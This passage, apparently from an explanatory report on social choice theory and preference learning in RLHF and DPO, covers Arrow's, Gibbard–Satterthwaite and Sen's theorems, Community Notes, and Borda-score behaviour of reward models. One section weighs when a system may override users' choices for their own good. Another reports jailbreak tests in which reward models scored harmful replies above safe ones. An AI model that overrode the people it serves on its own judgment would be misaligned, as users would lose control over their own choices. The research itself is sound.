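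One result on tone shows how hard it is to tell whether a choice reflects what people want. Very negative replies beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some visitors ask the chatbot to insult them. In those cases, correcting for tone would penalise the model that best did what the visitor asked.

The size of a style effect also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site returned its ranking of search tools to plain Bradley–Terry in August 2025 because style worked differently there. In May 2026, the site began correcting for two other biases in votes from a new kind of comparison. Visitors favoured the reply on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. A rival ranking described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also corrects for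 loading time. That is an easier case because few people would count a fast connection as part of an answer's quality.

It is hard to test whether such corrections bring a ranking closer to what people want. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar correction to a benchmark with an AI judge, by predicting the judge's verdicts as if both replies were equally long. This raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But Chatbot Arena had not yet introduced style control, so the result shows closer agreement with visitors' votes, which may themselves have favored longer replies.

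### Surrogates

The same lecture covers "surrogates", a term Stanford's schedule doesn't define. In statistics, a surrogate is a quick or plentiful measurement used in place of a slow or scarce one. A website might have billions of clicks but only a few thousand survey answers about whether people were glad they clicked. Kleinberg et al. recommend using the small dataset to interpret the large one.

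Suppose users click on 10% of the recipes they see and 25% of the angry political posts. In a survey, they say they are glad of 60% of their clicks on recipes and 20% of their clicks on angry posts. Ranking by clicks favours the angry posts. Ranking by the chance that a user will click and be glad of it favours recipes, by 6% to 5%. The survey doesn't have to cover every user or post, provided the relationship between clicking and being glad of it holds for similar ones.

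The relationship between what users click and what they are glad to have clicked may no longer hold once a system optimises for it. If writers learn that recipes now rank highly and start giving dull ones irresistible headlines, clicks on recipes will rise, but users will be glad of a smaller share of them. The website then needs a new survey to measure that share.

Milli tried a related approach on Twitter, with data from millions of users. The approach assumes that one rare signal, such as pressing "don't show me this", is strong evidence of whether a person values a post. The model learns from that signal how to interpret likes, replies and other behaviour. Milli checked qualitatively how well the resulting scores captured what users value, which is weaker evidence than a trial showing that users were better off.

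### Choices that are too hard to make well

The second Inversion lecture covers bounded rationality, which is how people choose when they have limited time, memory or computing power. It also covers "computationally tractable choice", a theory by Modibo Camara, one of the course's guest lecturers. The theory rules out any pattern of choice that no person or computer could work out in a reasonable time.

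A shopper who can take or leave each of 30 products has over a billion possible baskets. If each product's value depends on what else is in the basket, finding the best basket may be infeasible. Deciding on each product separately takes only 30 decisions. Economists call this shortcut choice bracketing.

Camara proves, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that choices that are both tractable and consistent with maximising expected utility must look like a form of choice bracketing. Camara also shows that people with limited computing power can be better off using shortcuts that look irrational to an observer.

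Choices can be consistent without reflecting real preferences, so consistency alone does not justify inferring preferences from choices. A shopper who decides product by product might buy two desserts when they would rather have one dessert and some fruit. Their purchases would fit a utility function in which the second dessert is worth as much as the first, but that function would describe their shortcut of judging each product separately, not their preferences.

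### When a system may override a choice

If choices can be mistaken, a system might sometimes serve people better by not following them. The Stanford book recommends following people's preferences by default and lists the exceptions. Its "Aggregation" chapter says that paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own sake, may be justified in four situations:

- The system knows something that the user doesn't, such as a long-term effect on health.
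- Fatigue, addiction or cognitive decline impairs the user's judgment.
- The choice harms the user's future self.
- The consequences are severe and irreversible.

The "Inversion" chapter also covers choices that harm other people, and individually reasonable choices that add up to a collective harm. For example, an assistant for peer reviewers might soften the tone of a needlessly harsh review without changing its verdict on the paper.

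The book also says that a system that overrides users should tell them so and explain why, intervene as lightly as it can, and let them insist on their original choice. These rules suit the pantry, which could order small bags, explain the change and offer a button for large ones. The last rule doesn't always suit a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a drug. The book notes that such a refusal may protect the user, other people or both. Letting the user insist makes sense if only the user is at risk, but it defeats the purpose if the refusal is meant to protect others.

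One objection, from the book itself, is that a system that corrects people has to correct them towards some standard, and community standards often reflect the dominant group's habits. The assistant could edit out a reviewer's different but legitimate style. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) similarly object that nudging requires assumptions about what is good for everyone.

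A more basic objection is that a system can't know a choice was a mistake until it has solved the inversion problem. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies here too. By assuming the right kind of irrationality, a designer can present any override as serving the user's real preferences. The book suggests learning from whether users welcome or resent an intervention, but a tired or tempted user's resentment is just as hard to interpret as their original choice.

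Ludwig and colleagues propose algorithms that help people think through their choices instead of correcting those choices. The pantry could ask its owner on a calm day how many bags to keep in stock, then keep to that number until the owner changes it on another calm day. This still favours the calm self over the hungry one, but it lets the owner set the limit.

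## Combining many people's preferences: what the theorems rule out

One model usually has to answer many people, and they would disagree even if its developer knew exactly what each of them wanted. The best-known theorems of social choice theory prove that no rule for combining their preferences has every property people would like.

This difficulty does not arise with only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never makes a winner lose because a voter switched to it. Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) goes through the proof for students on an AI master's degree in Groningen. Annotators usually compare two replies at a time, so a developer could settle each pair by majority, but with three or more replies the results may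 not form a consistent ranking.

### Three annotators and a cycle

Suppose three annotators rank three replies.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Each of the three annotators is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can match all three results, because A would have to score higher than itself.

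So there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. If three people each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6%, would produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become more likely under random rankings as the numbers of voters and options grow, but even small systematic patterns in people's preferences can make them much rarer.

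Even when a Condorcet winner exists, that candidate can lose. Garg's Cornell Tech course, *Networks and Markets*, includes an example with 100 voters: 45 rank the candidates A, B, C; 40 rank them C, B, A; and 15 rank them B, A, C. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 55 to 45 and C by 60 to 40. But if voters name only their first choice, A wins and B comes last.

The Borda score uses the whole ranking. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, so with three options a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1. In Garg's example, B wins with 115 points, while A gets 105 and C gets 80. B is also the Condorcet winner.

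The position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three respected rules for combining preferences choose three different winners.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C has the highest Borda score, with 25 points to B's 24. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes, elects A. The voters' majority preferences form a cycle. Ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle at the narrowest majority, elects B.

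### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow considered every possible rule that turns each person's ranking of the options into a group ranking. He proposed conditions, now usually listed as five, that a good rule should meet.

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the group's ranking covers every pair and has no cycles. Ties are allowed.
- Unanimity, also called the weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
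- Arrow's independence condition: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever others think.

The theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and at least three options. Majority voting on each pair of options meets every condition except ordering.

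The three annotators' rankings also show why the conditions conflict. A coalition is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever all the coalition's members do. By unanimity, the coalition of everyone is decisive. Suppose we split a decisive coalition into two parts. The first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and anyone outside the coalition ranks them C, A, B.

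1. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group does too.
2. If the group prefers A to C, the first part has got its way alone, because everyone else prefers C to A.
3. If it doesn't, then C is at least level with A. B is above C, so B is above A. The second part has then got its way alone, because everyone else prefers A to B.

By independence, the part that won would win that pair again whatever people thought of the third option. It also wins other pairs. Suppose it can impose A over C, and its members rank A above C and C above D, while everyone else ranks C above both A and D. The group then ranks A above C, and by unanimity C above D. The group must therefore rank A above D, whatever the others think of those two. Similar steps extend this power to every pair, so the winning part is decisive. Every decisive coalition of two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive one, and repeated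 splitting ends with one person, who is a dictator.

Stanford University's chapter summary lists only unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship. The other two conditions are part of the chapter's definition of a rule, so a student revising from the summary could wonder why majority voting isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

### Arrow's independence is not Luce's

Luce and Arrow each have a condition called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but the two are different. Luce's is about one person's odds of choosing each option as the set of options changes. Arrow's is about a group whose options stay fixed while its members' ballots vary, and it requires the group's ranking of two options to stay the same unless someone changes how they rank those two.

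Neither condition implies the other. Commuters whose choices violate Luce's condition when a blue bus is added can still vote on each pair of options by majority, which satisfies Arrow's condition. People whose choices follow Luce's formula exactly can still combine their rankings by adding Borda scores, which violates Arrow's. Bradley–Terry assumes Luce's condition, but this doesn't guarantee that a system built on it satisfies Arrow's, and replacing it with a richer choice model wouldn't avoid Arrow's theorem.

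### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow took people's rankings as given, but voters can lie about them. In Garg's example, 20 of A's 45 supporters could rank B last instead of second. B's Borda score would fall from 115 to 95 and C's would rise to 100, so A would win with 105. If all 45 did this, C, their least favorite, would win with 125.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers rules that always pick a single winner from people's rankings, without using chance. Suppose that

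- voters may submit any ranking,
- at least three options can win, each under some set of ballots, and
- no voter can ever get a winner they like better by misreporting their ranking.

Then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite among the options that can win always does.

If no voter can ever gain by lying, the voting rule must satisfy a form of independence. Suppose A wins, and one voter then reorders their ballot without moving anything from below A to above it. A must still win. Suppose B won instead. If the old ballot ranked B above A, a voter with those preferences would have gained by submitting the new ballot. If the old ballot ranked A above B, so does the new one, and a voter with the new preferences would gain by submitting the old ballot. Rearranging the options below the winner therefore can't change the result, and the rest of the proof shows that there is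 a dictator in much the same way as Arrow's.

The theorem requires that at least three options can win, a condition that is easy to overlook. Even with three options on the ballot, a rule that ignores C and holds a majority vote between A and B gives nobody a reason to lie. Garg states the theorem for "three or more outcomes", which is correct only if "outcomes" means possible winners rather than names on the ballot. In Stanford's summary, non-dictatorial rules are "always manipulable", but the next point describes one that can't be manipulated when voters' preferences have a particular shape.

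### Disagreement along a line

Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be put in a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, five people might be asked how cautious a chatbot should be with medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal levels are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, numbers taken from one of Stanford's exercises.

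The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur in such cases. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite, here 5, is the Condorcet winner. The median voter and everyone above them prefer 5 to any lower level, and the median voter and everyone below them prefer it to any higher level. The three annotators' rankings don't fit on any line. Each reply is somebody's last choice, so one annotator likes the middle reply less than both of its neighbours, whichever reply is placed there.

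Nobody can benefit from lying when the median is used. The person at 1 can move it only by claiming an ideal above 5, which would raise it further from 1. Lying can help when scores are averaged. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the first evaluator reports 0, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they want, but the median stays at 6.

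Hervé Moulin generalised the median rule in 1980 by adding "phantom" votes at fixed points. Stanford's exercise puts phantoms at 2 and 8, which leaves the median at 5, so students may not see what phantoms are for. Two phantoms at 9 would raise the median to 7. A designer could use phantoms to favour caution unless enough voters disagree.

Replies could plausibly be ordered on a single scale by how cautious they are. But whole replies also differ in warmth, length and accuracy, and majority preferences can cycle again as soon as there are two dimensions. Discussion may help by getting people to see an issue in terms of the same scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberative polling experiments that are consistent with this, but says more evidence is needed.

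### A weaker independence condition

Another way out is to relax independence. The same encyclopedia entry has an example with 15 voters and four options.

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, X, Z, W | X, Y, W, Z |
| 6 | X, Z, W, Y | X, Z, W, Y |
| 8 | Z, X, Y, W | Z, X, Y, W |

The Borda score gives an option 3 points for each first place, down to 0 for each last place. Z beats X by 37 to 36 before the change, and X beats Z by 37 to 36 after it. Nobody changed how they rank X against Z, so the Borda score violates Arrow's independence condition.

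However, the first voter's change is relevant, because X and Z were next to each other on their ballot and now have two options between them, which suggests a stronger preference for X. Stanford's chapter gives a weaker condition that allows for this, under which the choice between two options may depend on how each voter orders them and how many options the voter places between them. The Borda score satisfies this condition as well as unanimity, universal domain and non-dictatorship. The chapter's bibliographic notes don't say where the condition comes from, but Eric Maskin's 2025 article, *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues for it.

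The number of options ranked between X and Z is a crude measure of how strongly someone prefers one to the other, because it depends on which options are on the list. Someone who ranked several near-identical replies between them would seem to have a strong preference even if they barely cared.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, looks for support across a divide. Users rate proposed notes as helpful or not. As Garg explains, the system works out from past ratings which users tend to disagree, without asking about their politics. In Stanford's version of the model, a user's rating of a note is, apart from random noise,

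μ + α + β + p × q

where μ is a constant, α is how generous the rater is, β is the note's quality, p is the rater's viewpoint and q is the note's slant. The site then displays notes whose β is above a threshold. The printed formula gives α the subscript for the note, but it belongs to the rater.

Garg's example has two groups of raters. One note gets 62 helpful ratings from the first group and 5 from the second, while another note gets 32 from each. The first note wins on raw votes, 67 to 64, but Garg points out that a "bridging" score could rank the second higher.

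Whether Stanford's formula does so depends on the sizes of the two groups. Suppose everyone rates both notes and the groups' viewpoints are +1 and −1. The difference between the notes' β values then equals the difference between their approval rates averaged over the two groups. With 100 raters in the first group and 50 in the second, those averages are 36% for the one-sided note and 48% for the other, so the other note wins. With 100 raters in each group, they are 33.5% and 32%, so the one-sided note still wins.

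So the formula stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it doesn't guarantee that a note has support from both, although the chapter claims it does. Requiring a minimum level of support from each group would guarantee this. The chapter also compares a successful note to a Condorcet winner, which is misleading because the favourite of a united 60% majority is always a Condorcet winner, even if the other 40% hate it. Stanford refers readers to X's public documentation for the rules applied in practice, which is worth checking before treating this formula as a description of the live system.

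### Do the theorems bind a trained model?

Conitzer and colleagues note that Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF in 2023. They draw a milder conclusion, arguing that designers should weaken the theorem's independence condition and then choose carefully among the many rules this allows. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey limits more specific to systems trained on feedback. How far the classical theorems apply depends on which of their premises hold for such systems.

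Both theorems are about people who want different things. Annotators checking whether an answer is factually correct are estimating the same fact, and combining their votes makes the result more reliable. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 is right 92% of the time. Garg separates combining preferences from estimating facts at the start of the lecture, and points out that experts should count for more on facts but usually not on preferences. RLHF datasets mix the two, so giving experts extra weight on medical facts could easily give them extra weight on tone as well.

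A theorem similar to Arrow's covers rules that return only a winner, or even a set of acceptable options, so it doesn't help much that a chatbot writes one reply at a time and may not need a full ranking. Standard RLHF produces a full ranking anyway, because the reward model gives every reply a score. RLHF therefore meets the ordering condition automatically and must break another condition if people's rankings can take any form.

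Independence is the obvious condition to give up, but a reward model can also violate unanimity. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues about reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. For the logistic loss and many others, there are cases in which every annotator prefers one reply and the trained model scores the other higher. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so training can get a pair wrong even when everyone agrees on it, if that fits the rest better. The theorem doesn't show that such cases are common, but the usual voting rules never violate unanimity.

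Language models choose their words partly at random, and neither theorem in its standard form covers random rules. A developer could draw an annotator at random for each prompt and have the model give that person's favourite reply. No annotator would gain by lying or be a permanent dictator. However, if one annotator in 100 favoured a dangerous reply, one user in 100 would get it. Randomness is easier to defend on controversial questions. Conitzer and colleagues argue that always giving the same answer to such questions leaves out one side's considerations. They also suggest choosing several representative answers and listing them all.

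The most promising way around Arrow's theorem is to use strength of preference, which his framework excludes. If utilities were comparable between people, a developer could add them up, but pooled comparisons don't reveal those utilities. Suppose a quarter of readers choose reply A over reply B 95% of the time, and the other three quarters choose it 35% of the time. Overall, each reply is chosen half the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first group values A about 2.9 more than B, and the others value B only 0.6 more than A, so A is better on average by about 0.27. As with the car and the buses, the pooled data would look the same if every reader were indifferent.

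Halpern and colleagues also report a limit, proved by Gölz and colleagues, on every rule that sees only one comparison from each annotator. In the model, utilities range from 0 to 1, and the probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of η times A's utility minus B's. When η is large, people nearly always pick the reply they prefer, so their choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer it. In the worst case, any such rule then achieves at most about 2/η of the best possible average utility, or roughly a tenth if η is 20. Asking each annotator for two comparisons can, under fairly mild conditions, reveal what types of people there are and how many of each.

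Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem matters only if people have a reason to lie about their preferences and know enough to do it well. Contractors paid per comparison rarely have such a reason, but a campaign group rating a public chatbot might. Conitzer and colleagues warn that relying on voters' ignorance to prevent manipulation is like relying on obscurity for computer security.

Both theorems cover every possible combination of rankings, but real disagreements may be less varied. Developers could check by asking the same people to rank several replies and seeing whether the majority preferences form cycles.

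Arrow's theorem alone therefore seems a weak objection to RLHF. It shows that a developer has to give up one of its conditions, and independence is a reasonable one to drop because it forbids using information about how much people care. The limit on pooled comparisons is more serious because it applies to every voting rule and only better data can remove it.

### Sen's paradox and personalised answers

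A system could also give different people different answers, so that they don't have to agree. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that splits up and goes to several restaurants. They add that this approach can divide people unnecessarily and that separate AI systems with different goals might come into conflict. Halpern and colleagues mention the risk that personalised models will narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

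Amartya Sen found a deeper problem in 1970. Two people, whom Stanford calls Prude and Lewd, disagree about a controversial book. The three possibilities are that Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

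Either Prude, Lewd or nobody will read a book. Prude would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd would most like Prude to read it and be shocked. If people decide for themselves what to read, "nobody" beats "Prude", because Prude doesn't want to read it, and "Lewd" beats "nobody", because Lewd does. But both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so unanimity requires that "Prude" beat "Lewd", which creates a cycle.

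Sen proved that no rule can accept all possible preferences, respect unanimity, and give at least two people each the final say over one pair of options. The theorem does not require Arrow's independence condition, so dropping that condition, as the Borda score does, does not avoid the result.

The paradox depends on what Stanford calls nosy preferences, preferences about what happens to other people. If Prude and Lewd cared only about their own reading, Lewd would read the book and both would be satisfied. Even with their nosy preferences, a chatbot that gave each of them what they asked for would still give the book to Lewd, although both would rather it went to Prude. That seems acceptable, since hardly anyone would force a book on Prude to satisfy a shared wish of this kind. Sen himself presented the example as a criticism of unanimity.

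Some nosy preferences deserve more weight. Stanford's other examples include not wanting strangers to see instructions for making bombs and not wanting anyone's private data disclosed. Personalisation can't settle those cases, because the others object to what one user receives.

### How courses teach the theorems

Two open courses taught in 2026 cover the same theorems in a single lecture.

| Material | Theorems | Responses to them | Connection to AI |
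|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University's chapter | Arrow, Gibbard–Satterthwaite, Sen | Median voter, Borda, Community Notes | Throughout |
| Garg, Cornell Tech | Arrow, Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Borda, instant runoff, Community Notes | Closing paragraph |
| Blum, Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) | Arrow, Gibbard–Satterthwaite | None listed | None in the course description |

On 4 February, Blum (2026) spent one 80-minute class of *Algorithmic Game Theory* on voting rules, axioms and both theorems. The course is "proof-oriented", so its students are the most likely to have seen the theorems proved. Stanford's lecture plan allows 20 minutes for the two theorems, which is enough to state them carefully but not to prove both, and another 10 for what they imply for RLHF.

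Garg gives the theorems only in rough form and spends more time on worked elections, so these notes are the easiest place to start. In the last paragraph, Garg discusses data labelling and the use of language models as judges, and asks whether a simple majority is the right way to combine such judgments. Cornell Tech also scheduled a guest lecture on 18 February by Paul Gölz, whose research includes aligning AI with people who disagree with each other.

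Of the three, only Stanford's chapter has students apply the theorems to AI. One discussion question is whether annotators would vote strategically if they knew how their labels would be used, and in one exercise, students recreate Sen's paradox in content moderation. The further reading includes a 2024 work by Conitzer on AI policy but not the position paper on human feedback, which would be the better assignment for students who have just learned Arrow's theorem.

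## The voting rule hidden in RLHF and DPO

A reward model gives every reply one score, so it produces a single ranking even when annotators disagree. Anyone who fits a reward model to pooled comparisons is therefore using a voting rule, whether or not they intend to. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, that rule ranks replies by Borda score.

### Why fitted utilities follow the Borda score

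As the section on choice models explained, a Bradley–Terry fit stops moving a reply's utility once the model predicts as many wins as the reply actually had. With equally many comparisons of every pair, dividing by the number of comparisons gives, for each reply x,

observed average win rate of x = average over rivals y of 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_x − V_y)))

The left side is x's Borda score, averaged over voters and rivals. The right side is the average the model predicts. If x has a higher utility than y, the model gives x a better chance than y of beating any third reply, and a better than even chance of beating y. So x has the higher predicted average and, because the two sides are equal, the higher Borda score.

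*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that a penalty on large utilities does not change the order, because the term it adds grows with V_x.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for preference learning from people who disagree. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. They don't assume that the pooled choices follow Bradley–Terry. The underlying mathematics is older, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also credit a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues on Borda voting and Zermelo's method.

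### Five voters and three replies

Suppose five voters rank three replies. Three voters rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, and 60% of voters put it first. But B has the highest Borda score, with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2.

The fitted utilities are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Result | Share of voters | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
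| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets every reply's average right even though it is wrong about every pair. If the three replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, RLHF will produce a language model that writes B about 95% of the time.

B is a defensible choice, because nobody ranks it last and two of the five voters rank A last. The result's dependence on C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without C in the dataset, A would win by 60% to 40%. This dependence violates Arrow's independence condition, as any use of the Borda score does. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF also inherits the Borda score's weakness to strategic voting. Here A's three supporters could make A win by claiming to rank B last.

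### Average utility and hidden context

The rankings don't show whether A or B is better on average. Here are two sets of utilities that would produce exactly the same votes.

| Reply | Case 1: three voters | Case 1: two voters | Case 1: average | Case 2: three voters | Case 2: two voters | Case 2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
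| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The Borda score picks the best reply in case 2, but in case 1 it picks B. Yet in case 1, A is far better on average, and for every pair of replies a majority prefers the one with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that no method using only pooled comparisons can always recover the order of the average utilities. Bradley–Terry does recover that order if people's departures from the average are independent across replies and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each reply. These conditions seem unlikely to hold for a controversial reply, which some people love and others hate.

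They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. Their main experiment used an Anthropic dataset in which people judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each part and a third on both together, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 52% of these prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the combined model for 25%.

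Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. Ranking replies by the bottom 1% point of that range cut the combined model's rate to 13%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Ranking them by the middle of the range gave a rate of 32%, worse than the ordinary model, so the benefit came from avoiding replies on which the labels conflicted.

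### The Stanford book's theorem about DPO

Stanford University's chapter on aggregation states a theorem that DPO "upweights responses proportionally to their Borda scores". The theorem is correct about the order of the responses. DPO's implied reward for a response is β log(π / π_ref), and training fits these rewards with Bradley–Terry, so the responses with the highest Borda scores are the ones whose probabilities grow by the largest factors.

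The theorem is wrong in general, because the factor by which DPO multiplies a reply's probability need not be proportional to the reply's Borda score. If readers prefer the first of two replies 80% of the time, the fitted rewards differ by ln 4, so DPO multiplies the odds of writing the first reply by 4^(1/β). With β = 0.1, that is 4^10, or about a million, but the Borda scores are 80% and 20%, a ratio of only 4. The theorem does hold for two replies if β = 1, but with three replies it can fail even then. In the five-voter example with β = 1, the factor for B is 4.7 times the factor for C, but B's Borda score is only 3.5 times C's.

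The book's proof sketch ends at the fitting condition, which establishes the order but not the proportions. The loss formula in the sketch also contains a mistake. Its two terms are mathematically identical, so people's choices have no effect on the loss. Swapping the two replies in the first term corrects the formula.

The book's code demonstration checks only that the two rankings match, so students who run it won't discover the problem. One of the chapter's learning outcomes is to show that DPO's ideal policy maximises the expected Borda score. Such a policy would always output the Borda winner, but DPO approaches this behaviour only as β shrinks towards zero.

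### Which rivals and whose votes

The theorem assumes that the replies in each comparison come from the reference policy, so a reply's score depends on which replies that policy tends to produce. In the five-voter example, if a reply compared with itself counts as a draw, A's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's when the opposing reply is A or B, and 40 points lower when it is C. A and B are therefore level when C makes up 20% of the reference policy's replies, and A comes first when C is rarer.

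The Stanford book warns that labelling teams may show some kinds of reply too often, which changes these weights, and that different annotators may judge different pairs. If only A's three supporters compared A with B, A's average win rate would rise from 60% to 80% and B's would fall from 70% to 50%.

The third warning goes too far, because DPO can still correspond to a clean voting rule when Bradley–Terry doesn't describe people's preferences. The five voters' choices don't fit Bradley–Terry, but the fitted utilities still follow the Borda score exactly.

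The reference policy also gives some people more influence than others. Stanford University gives the example of an assistant for peer reviewers. A reference policy trained on all past reviews favours people who write many of them, who tend to be senior researchers, people at prestigious institutions and native English speakers. If 30 senior reviewers have written 10 reviews each and 70 junior reviewers have written two each, the senior reviewers make up 30% of the group but have written 68% of the reviews.

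The book suggests training a separate reference policy for each reviewer and averaging them, or giving each group a share in proportion to its size. Two reviews are too few to train a language model, but developers could get a similar effect by dividing each review's weight by the number of reviews its author wrote. The book acknowledges that giving reviewers equal weight makes the estimates noisier. Here, the 440 reviews would be about as informative as 263 equally weighted reviews.

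The comparisons are a separate source of influence, so reweighting the reviews wouldn't correct them. A reviewer who judges ten times as many pairs as a colleague would still have ten times as many votes.

### When the model overrules everyone

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model that scores replies by a weighted sum of their features can contradict a unanimous preference, which the Borda score never does. A small example illustrates how this happens.

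Suppose replies differ in length and accuracy, measured relative to reply R.

| Reply | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose that for 60% of people, utility is length plus twice accuracy, and the other 40% care only about brevity. Everyone prefers S to R, the first group because S is more accurate and the second because it is shorter. But a linear reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair gives length a weight of about 0.18 and accuracy about 0.14, so it scores S below R.

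P and Q are both longer and more accurate than R and S, and 60% of people prefer them. Those comparisons largely determine the weights, while R and S are so alike that putting them in the wrong order barely affects the loss. That mistake does little harm by itself, but the same weights would also rank a new reply below R if it were one point shorter and one point more accurate, even though everyone would strongly prefer it.

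Ge and colleagues prove that such failures can occur with any convex loss that can fall below its value at a tie, if the loss is either strictly convex or never decreases. These methods can also contradict a majority ranking that has no cycles, even when a linear model could reproduce it. Using only the majority's choice for each pair prevents these contradictions but not the earlier failures.

Their alternative builds a ranking from the top down. Each place goes to the reply that wins the most pairwise majorities, among those that a linear model could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. This satisfies both conditions if each person's own ranking could come from a linear model. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing RLHF methods.

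A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with suitable limits on the parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Two features and three voters are enough. But their examples need more replies as the model becomes more flexible, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The theorem shows only that each model fails on some dataset, so it doesn't establish that a large model fails on ordinary data.

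For linear models, Hollender and Kraiczy recover unanimity by changing the data. Unanimity holds if the differences between compared replies point evenly in every direction and all have the same length, and if at least two voters have different preferences. Majorities can still lose under these conditions, but they doubt that this is a fault. With two groups, strict majority rule would make the reward model switch entirely from one group's preferences to the other's as support passed 50%.

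*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead penalises a linear model for contradicting majority and unanimous preferences. On a dataset of individual annotators' choices, this reduced violations by 16% compared with a linear Bradley–Terry model. This modest gain is probably a more realistic guide than the theorems to what a developer can expect.

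### Near-duplicates

As the section on dueling bandits showed, near-copies can change which option has the highest Borda score. In the five-voter example, each copy of A adds a rival that A ties with and that B beats only 40% of the time. With two copies, A's score equals B's, and with three it is higher.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard fitting has this weakness, then correct it with weights. They represent each reply as a point in a space where similar replies are close together. A reply's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other reply in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two replies' weights. Adding a near-copy of a reply therefore mostly reduces the original's weight. The guarantee that this correction works requires that each annotator value similar replies similarly and that the data reflect the true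 win rate for every pair.

They tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator. Adding near-copies changed the standard reward model's highest-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores stayed roughly the same. They caution that the test doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. The weights also depend on how the developer defines the space of possible replies. A bizarre reply that resembles no others could get a very large weight, which would be hard to justify.

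### How much average utility can be lost

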